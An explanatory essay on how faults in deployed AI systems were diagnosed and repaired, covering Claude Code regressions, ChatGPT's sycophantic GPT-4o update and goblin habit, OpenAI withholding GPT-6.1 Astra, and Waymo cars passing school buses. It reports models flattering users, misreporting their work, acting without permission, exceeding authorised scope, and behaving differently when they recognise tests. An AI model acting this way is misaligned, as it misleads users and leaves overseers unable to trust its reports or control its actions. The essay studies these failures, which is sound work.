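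Scores vary by more than this even when nothing is broken. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They tested three models with two sets of supporting software and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a drop of 0.8 points in a model that passes half its tasks takes about 60,000 independent answers from each version.

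The machines that run an evaluation also affect the score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same model scored 6 points higher on one programming test when engineers removed the limits on computing resources such as memory. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences below 3 points unless the test conditions match. The tasks can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in another popular test, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

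Anthropic restricts engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects privacy, but it also kept engineers from seeing the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. The reports they did receive were inconsistent, because three faults were causing different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change in traffic.

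Better conventional testing might have helped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a comment by Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code) and by plans that relied mainly on more evaluations. The criticism seems fair for approximate top-k, because a program can easily check whether an operation has returned the largest number in a list, while people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer has become slightly worse. But the test would have had to run on a TPU with one of the batch sizes that triggered the fault.

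OpenAI had similar trouble with Codex, its programming assistant. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported for the Codex team that a full-time investigation had found several small causes for users' complaints, but no single large one. The causes included slightly weaker results on some older hardware and a sampling bug that made answers switch language in mid-sentence. The bug affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a January 2026 report by a user who writes as johnzfitch, the investigation missed a regression caused by a change to the program's start-up code that had reached users on 1 October, a month before OpenAI published its findings.

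### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems. The next decline in quality came from Claude Code, the software between the user and the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces it to three changes.

One was deliberate. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which controls how long Claude works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, but most left the new default in place even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. The company reversed the change on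 7 April.

A genuine bug followed on 26 March. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that the model can refer back to it at each turn. To save work, the server also keeps a processed copy of the conversation, a *cache*, but discards it after a period of inactivity. Anthropic decided that when a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code should remove the old reasoning once, so that the server had less text to process again. Instead, it went on removing reasoning at every later turn. A simplified sketch, not Anthropic's own code, shows how this can happen:

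```python
if idle_minutes > 60:
    clear_reasoning = True

if clear_reasoning:
    keep_only_latest(reasoning)
```

Nothing sets `clear_reasoning` back to `False`, so one long break affects the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier decisions, and users reported that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Each removal of reasoning also prevented the server from reusing its cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

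The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and use by Anthropic's staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

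The last change was an instruction in the *system prompt*, the text that a company places before every conversation. On 16 April, Anthropic told Claude to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools and, in most cases, no more than 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

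Engineers also tested whether Claude could have caught the caching bug in advance. They gave Anthropic's automated review tool the faulty code changes and the related code. The tool found the bug when it used Opus 4.7, but not when it used the older Opus 4.6. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it concerns one known bug and Anthropic doesn't report how many times it ran the test or how many false alarms the tool raises. The company has good reason to improve such tools. By October 2026 Claude was writing roughly 90 percent of Claude Code, and according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), nobody on the team keeps a complete picture of the program in mind.

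One user, Stella Laurenzo, had analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had become quicker to edit code and less likely to study it first. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, her findings fit the three causes well, although the postmortem does not confirm all of them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

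Outsiders also find it hard to tell a bug from a policy. Anthropic wrote in the April postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models, but for two days in June 2026 it secretly limited Claude Fable 5's help with building advanced language models. The company estimated that this affected about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to the news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). In November, Anthropic representative Edwin Arbus called the secrecy a mistake. He denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage users' work and suggested that complaints about unfinished tasks might stem from the model being too cautious, which would be a fault in its learned behaviour.

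### Repairs in a known place

Once engineers had found the causes described in the two postmortems, they knew exactly what to change: a routing rule, a server configuration, the choice of top-k operation, a default setting, the code that cleared old reasoning and a line in a prompt. None of the repairs required retraining a model.

Nobody established whether the compiler fault had affected Sonnet 4. The prompt line was easy to delete, but its wording didn't clearly suggest that it would make Claude worse at programming, and only an evaluation showed that it did. The caching bug was the most conventional of the six. Adding `clear_reasoning = False` after the last line of the sketch above repairs it, and a programmer can see from the code that one long break will now clear the old reasoning only once.

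## Faults learned from rewards: ChatGPT's flattery and its goblins

OpenAI has described two faults in ChatGPT that were in the model's weights, unlike the faults in Claude's servers and in Claude Code. It traced both to the rewards it had used in training. An update in April 2025 made the model GPT-4o flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The other fault, a habit of mentioning goblins, appeared in several models before anyone found the cause.

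### How a reward changes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains an update to ChatGPT. Engineers start with a base model, which has learnt to predict text, and *fine-tune* it (train it further) on ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to each prompt, known as *rollouts*, and one or more reward signals are used to score them.

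The score covers the whole answer and doesn't show which words raised it, so training tends to make everything in a high-scoring answer a little more likely. Over many answers, the effects of most accidental choices cancel out, because those choices appear in bad answers as often as in good ones. But a word that appears even slightly more often in high-scoring answers becomes steadily more frequent, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

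OpenAI scores each answer by combining several signals, including whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight of each signal can decide which answer scores highest.

Suppose someone asks a model for an opinion on a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on a signal based on users' approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on the approval signal. The model starts out equally likely to give either answer.

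Many developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, since training might otherwise settle on whatever scores highest and abandon everything else. With the standard form of this penalty, the ideal end point is known exactly. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. With β at 0.05, the invented scores give these results:

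| Share of users' approval in the total | Score of frank answer | Score of flattering answer | Flattering answers after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 17 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 69 |

The frank answer scores higher until approval makes up a third of the total. If two teams each added a signal of this kind with a share of 0.2 and tested it separately, the frank answer would score higher in both tests, and the flattering answer would score higher only when somebody combined the two signals.

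### The update that flattered users

OpenAI builds its updates in much this way, testing many small changes to training separately and then combining them in one model. The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

The signal made sense, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and published no measurements of each change's effect. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A rating given seconds after an answer can't show whether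 the user later regretted taking the advice.

This fault is usually called *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as seeking human approval by exploiting quirks in the people who judge the answers, without improving the answers. Besides complimenting users, GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI admitted that it had not focused on how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where such answers can do the most harm.

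OpenAI tested the update in several ways before launch. It generally did well on the offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. None of the evaluations used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, so a model that flattered ordinary users could pass them.

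OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing the results with those for the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the update. However, this test oracle had the same bias as the reward, because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal. Training had just made the model more likely to produce answers that earn a thumbs-up, so OpenAI could expect good ratings whether or not the answers had improved.

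The only warning came from expert testers, employees who know the Model Spec well and spend time talking to each new model. Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly mentioned sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these unmeasured impressions against favourable numbers and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

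The rollout ended on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began a *rollback*, putting the previous version of the model back into service. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

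Deleting the thumbs-up signal from the training code would not have helped users that weekend, because training had already set the weights. To repair the model itself, OpenAI would have had to work out which combination of changes caused the fault, train again and repeat its tests, which had just missed the fault. The previous model still existed in full, and ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had already been using it, so OpenAI could restore it without a diagnosis. Doing so also undid any other improvements from the update.

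OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its approval process. It also promised to block launches over behavioural problems, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence against the model was only qualitative.

### On the trail of the goblins

The second fault was mostly harmless, and OpenAI documented it much better. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), no evaluation score fell and no training measurement jumped. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. These percentages don't show how common the words were, and OpenAI did not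 find the level especially alarming.

A few months later, with GPT-5.4, users and employees noticed many more of these creatures. This time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that told the model to be playful and to make fun of pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it. If the model had simply picked up a fashion from the internet, the goblins should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

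The instruction to use playful language in the Nerdy prompt explained some of the goblins, but their number seemed to grow from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that training was strengthening the habit. It used Codex to compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 percent of the datasets examined, it gave higher scores to the answers with the creature words.

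Comparing answers to the same task mattered because goblins are more likely in a fantasy story than in an answer about tax, and stories might score higher for some other reason. The comparison rules that out, but answers with goblins may also contain more jokes, and the reward may have been responding to the jokes. An engineer could test whether the word itself raises the score by changing only "goblin" in an answer and scoring it again. Training would make goblins more frequent in either case, but if the reward favours jokes in general, training could still promote some other catchphrase after goblins are filtered out.

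OpenAI still had to explain the remaining third of the goblin mentions, which appeared without the Nerdy personality. It had applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. It tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without that prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions tripled under the prompt, for example, they also roughly tripled without it, from a much lower starting point.

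The same weights produce both sets of answers. As with the two messages in the spam filter, an adjustment that makes goblins more likely under the Nerdy prompt can change weights that the model uses in other conversations. A network can learn to limit a habit to one prompt, but something in its training has to discourage the habit elsewhere. The Nerdy reward scored only conversations with the Nerdy prompt, so it did not discourage goblins in the others.

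The fine-tuning data also contributed to the problem. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often in its rollouts. OpenAI then used rollouts as fine-tuning examples, which made the model even more likely to use the word.

The growth can compound even if the reward never changes. Suppose 1 percent of answers mention a goblin and those answers score higher by β, as defined in the earlier formula. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of a goblin by e, or about 2.7. If each new model copies the previous model's rate from its fine-tuning data and then goes through the same training, the share rises from 1 percent to 2.7, 7 and then 17 percent over three rounds. These numbers are invented, and a real model would copy its data less exactly.

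When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter that removed every example mentioning a creature would also have removed good ones.

### Why GPT-5.5 needed an instruction

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. The drop required no change to the model's weights, because that personality had produced most of the mentions. To deal with the habit itself, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered its training data.

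These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the text that Codex sends to the model in each session.

Like the code that Anthropic added to its sampler in December 2024, the instruction suppresses the failure but leaves the fault in place. Users can check this, because OpenAI published a short command that starts Codex without the goblin lines. The instruction seems a reasonable repair for a verbal tic. Retraining a large model to remove one would be expensive, and going back to GPT-5.4 would have meant losing the new model's improvements without getting rid of the habit, which GPT-5.4 also had.

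An instruction would have been less effective against the flattery than against the goblins. An engineer can count mentions of goblins with a text search and quickly see whether the instruction works. But deciding whether an answer is too agreeable takes judgement, and a model that avoids compliments may still encourage a bad plan.

### What the explanation rests on

OpenAI attributed the goblins to a statistical association between a reward and a behaviour, supported by measurements taken throughout training. For the flattery, it only named a likely combination of changes and published no figures. But the goblin explanation doesn't identify any particular weights, and the measurements are also compatible with another cause, because some other part of training might have encouraged creature words in every conversation at the same time.

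The most direct test would be to train two copies of the model that differ only in whether they receive the Nerdy reward. OpenAI's account does not include this experiment, which would be expensive for a large model. Later models trained without the reward are a rough substitute, but OpenAI also filtered the data, so it would be unclear which change caused a decline in goblins.

*Data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the results, but doing this for millions of examples would take too much computation. Faster methods estimate how each example changed the weights and whether that change made the output more likely.

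In the spam filter, for example, one training step on the friend's message lowered each of the four weights by 0.62. The stranger's message uses three of those weights, so its score fell by 3 × 0.62, or 1.86, entirely because of the friend's message. In a large network, an example's effect depends on the other weights and on when in training the model sees it, so the attribution is only an estimate.

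OpenAI's text search could find only examples that contained the search terms. Data attribution could, in principle, rank those examples by their effect and also find playful answers that encouraged the habit without mentioning a goblin. It would be less useful if the habit came from thousands of examples that each contributed very little, which is how Kane thinks most bad behaviour in language models arises.

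Other researchers look inside the network. When a model processes text, its units produce a pattern of activity. Parts of that pattern, called *features*, often correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a tone of voice. One tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which can show causation as well as correlation.

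A team at OpenAI used this method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Earlier research had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The team produced the same effect with other kinds of bad examples and with reinforcement learning, and compared the network's features before and after training. The most influential feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the altered model reduced them. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour in their tests, though this does not show whether such repairs last.

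The goblins may have spread in a similar way, if the Nerdy reward strengthened a playful persona that the model also uses without the prompt. That is speculation, since OpenAI's account reports no study of internal features. Finding a feature for this persona would help to explain why a reward for one personality affected the others, but it would not show which reward had strengthened it. Wang and colleagues knew what had changed their model because they had chosen the bad examples. OpenAI found out what to remove from training by comparing scores.

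### A model held back

In September 2026, OpenAI found faults in a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and decided not to release it. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had come out earlier that month with strong claims about its safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did so 48 percent of the time when tested without the safeguards used in the public product.

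A score of zero on one test did not mean the fault was absent. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks reach a target through software or services it relies on.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October, as a model that could handle more complex tasks without human help. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in alignment tests, which assess whether a model does what people intend. It sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. Jain said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe (Reuters,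 *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

The model had improved in one respect: it was less prone to "laziness", or slackening when a task became difficult. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. Jain described one between persistence and staying within limits. A reward for completing hard tasks could produce both the improvement and the faults, since an agent could earn more of it by pressing on without permission or by falsely claiming to have finished. This is an inference from the pattern of faults, and Jain did not attribute the behaviour to a particular reward.

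Like the rollback of GPT-4o, withholding the model protected the public from its faults without requiring OpenAI to understand them. It also avoided the days of exposure that came before the rollback. But it did not repair the faults, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI intended to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning. The decision was in line with OpenAI's promise of May 2025 to treat behaviour as a reason to block a launch. It was probably easier to make this time because the evidence came from tests rather than from a feeling that something was off.

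On 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also briefly paused training its most capable models, and had recently resumed after cutting off their internet access. The pause followed an incident with a different model.

It isn't clear that GPT-6.2 fixed the faults that kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. Both comparisons were with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether GPT-6.2 is better or worse than GPT-6.1.

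GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better in the test, so thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and interprets an unchanged score as a decline.

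## A software recall that did not end the failures: Waymo and school buses

OpenAI caught the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before release, but Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, found a fault in its software only after its cars had begun to drive past stopped school buses. Within three months of the first known case, Waymo had identified a cause, updated every car and filed a recall, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses.

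An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, the *stop arm*, while children get on or off. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that every state requires cars in both directions to stop for the bus on a two-lane road without a median, though the rules for wider roads vary. The specification is essentially that the car must stay stopped until the lights go off and the arm folds in.

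### The fault in the August release

Waymo described the fault in a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving software. It lists all of them as having the defect, whereas a recall for a faulty batch of brakes may include some cars whose brakes are fine.

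Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car that appeared to be blocking one would move on. This feature predated the fault, which began with a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as if it were blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

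| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo has the release in wide use |
| 22 September | First known failure: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then goes on before the arm folds in |
| 25 September | First of 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| October | Engineers study a rise in such events and find the cause |
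| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the cars in stages |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

None of these events led to a collision, and according to the report, the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working as the cars drove past.

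Waymo's own monitoring detected the failure of 22 September, and nobody issued a citation for it. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, and drove around its front and down its other side, near children getting off. The two accounts don't establish whether these were the same event. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that a media report of the Atlanta case prompted the investigation. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

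The Atlanta case also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its own video. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's assistant police chief said its bus drivers had reported nothing. But the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras film cars that pass while the stop arm is out, so the district had a good test oracle that didn't depend on Waymo. A district without them would probably have learnt of fewer cases.

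### Why a better prediction can make a car worse

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google used the term *entanglement* for a problem that arises when engineers try to improve one part of a trained system. They summarized it as "changing anything changes everything". If one input to a model changes, retraining may alter the weights on all the other inputs, much as one new message changed all four weights of the spam filter.

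The problem also arises between components. Sculley and colleagues pointed out that if one component's estimates are slightly wrong, a second component that uses them may have adapted to the errors. Correcting the estimates can then make the whole system worse.

Suppose a car estimates the probability that each nearby vehicle is about to move off, and gets out of the way of a priority vehicle when the estimate exceeds 0.7. The estimates below are invented:

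| Vehicle | Does it move off? | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| City bus about to leave its stop | yes | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Car about to leave a parking space | yes | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Parked van | no | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| School bus loading children | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The new method has a lower average error than the old one, 0.25 compared with 0.39. But its estimate for the school bus has crossed the threshold, so the car drives on. Nobody has changed the feature that gets the car out of the way, and a test of the predictions alone would show an improvement.

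Sculley and colleagues described the precaution of keeping the old version of a signal available until engineers have checked everything that uses it. The checking is harder if the engineers don't know all the uses, or if none of their tests includes a school bus loading children.

Hand-written software has similar problems. Anthropic's engineers exposed a compiler fault when they removed a workaround they thought they no longer needed. But a programmer can specify exactly what a function must return, and colleagues can rely on that specification when the code inside the function changes. For a learned prediction, engineers usually have only a level of accuracy to rely on, and errors can shift to more dangerous situations even as accuracy rises.

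The recall report doesn't state whether the prediction method was a trained network, though Waymo's other publications make this likely. Waymo's post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large trained network, the Waymo Foundation Model, as central to the company's approach. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) says the post describes AI that predicts the behaviour of other road users. Waymo (2024) also described using the foundation model to simulate other road users' behaviour.

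None of these descriptions identifies the software that the 3,067 cars were running in August 2025, so we are only inferring that the predictor was trained. The threshold in the example is only one way the fault could have arisen. The feature for getting out of the way might be either written code or learned behaviour. The report does establish that a change in one part of the system caused an older part to do harm.

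### What the remedy changed

After the update, according to the recall report, the software no longer puts getting out of another vehicle's way ahead of staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out. If both rules were ordinary code, the fault might look like this (a sketch, not Waymo's code):

```python
if blocking_priority_vehicle:
    move_on()
elif school_bus_loading:
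    wait()
```

The remedy would then amount to a change of order:

```python
if school_bus_loading:
    wait()
elif blocking_priority_vehicle:
    move_on()
```

In the second version, a wrong value for `blocking_priority_vehicle` does no harm while a school bus is loading. The repair therefore also covers wrong predictions nobody has seen yet, which retraining the predictor on known failures might miss. The report doesn't mention any change to the predictions.

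But the repaired rule still depends on `school_bus_loading`. To set it, the car has to recognise from its sensors that a vehicle is a school bus and that its signals are on, in sunlight and rain and from any angle. Nobody can define a school bus exactly in terms of camera pixels. If the car sets the variable incorrectly, changing the order of the rules won't help.

The update also contained other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, so a fall in failures afterwards would not show which change had worked. Waymo deployed it after "successful validation", according to the report, which does not describe the tests.

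Waymo says its software did not have this fault before 20 August. Rolling back to that earlier software might therefore have stopped these failures sooner, as a rollback did for the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the report doesn't discuss this option.

### After the update

Waymo wrote to the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) on 5 November to reassure it that software updates were in place. On 20 November, Austin ISD's lawyers replied in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that they had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five had happened after Waymo's letter. In one of these, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

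The timing of the update weakens those five cases as evidence against the repair. Waymo began the update on 5 November and didn't finish until 17 November, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo declined because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

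Later cases are harder to explain by timing. On 19 December, a Waymo car in Austin drove through an opposing lane while a child prepared to cross the street to a waiting bus. By late January 2026, Blad reports, Austin had documented 23 incidents. Atlanta had recorded nine, up from the six that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reported in December.

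The best-documented failure took place in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't impose rules, described it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before eight in the morning, in clear weather, a bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

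Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. Two days later, another Waymo car in Austin passed a bus on a route for students with special needs.

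The agent's wrong answer affected the input to the repaired rule. In the sketch, it set `school_bus_loading` to false, so the order of the two rules made no difference. Waymo had relied on a person to decide a case that its software found uncertain. The software contributed too, because it needed to ask and then acted on a single answer that contradicted the lights and the stop arms. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

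On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog's reading of the filing, reports that the agency has not found that the remedy failed and is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

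### Why the incidents may have continued

The simplest explanation for why most incidents came after the update is that the period after it was longer. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished updating the cars, and nearly a year passed between then and the query. Even if the weekly number of incidents had fallen by three quarters and stayed there, more than half of the total would have come after the update.

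Waymo's statement about citations makes this explanation less favorable to the company. If the incidents stopped in March, when the citations did, the later ones all fell within about 19 weeks. They must then have continued at roughly half the earlier weekly rate or more to outnumber the incidents of the previous nine weeks. If the incidents didn't stop in March, the absence of citations is poor evidence of a repair, because police can issue a citation only if somebody records and reports the event, and schools were closed for part of the period.

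Faster growth in driving is a weaker explanation. The query covers slightly fewer cars than the recall did. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and in August 2026, Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) described lessons from the company's first 200 million. If that round figure was current, the cars were still covering a little under two million miles a week. Miles are also a poor measure of how often the cars met a stopped school bus. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, but did not say how many of those encounters involved failures.

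Fairly good evidence suggests that there was at least one other fault. Atlanta's count begins in May 2025, and Austin's in the first week of classes in August, before Waymo had the August release in wide use. Waymo says this behaviour appeared only with that release, so any failure from those early weeks probably had a different cause. Austin had also counted 19 violations by 20 November, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault. At least seven violations were therefore not among those citations, although police may not have issued a citation for each violation.

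NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes two patterns. Some cars stopped briefly and then drove around the bus, which fits the recall report. Others passed the first stop arm, stopped abruptly alongside the bus and then passed the second. The second pattern looks more like a failure to recognise the signals in time than a decision to get out of the way. Waymo said in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that it and the district had collected data together on "various light patterns and conditions". Engineers would want such data if their cars had trouble recognising the lights.

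Human error contributed on 12 January, but one case doesn't show how often remote staff give wrong answers. The original fault may also have persisted in some situations. Footage from a bus camera can't show which cause was responsible, because a car that stops and then drives on looks the same whether its software classified it as being in the way, lost track of the flashing lights or received a wrong answer from remote staff.

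Waymo's records could distinguish between these explanations. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, sent on 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked for the software version in each incident, the timing of any request for remote help, and video showing the car's planned path beside its predictions for other road users. It also asked for a brief explanation of each decision and the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus. The software version would show whether the car had the remedy, and the predictions might show whether it had treated itself as an obstruction. With the number of encounters, NHTSA could calculate the failure rate before and after the update, although counts this small vary a good deal by chance.

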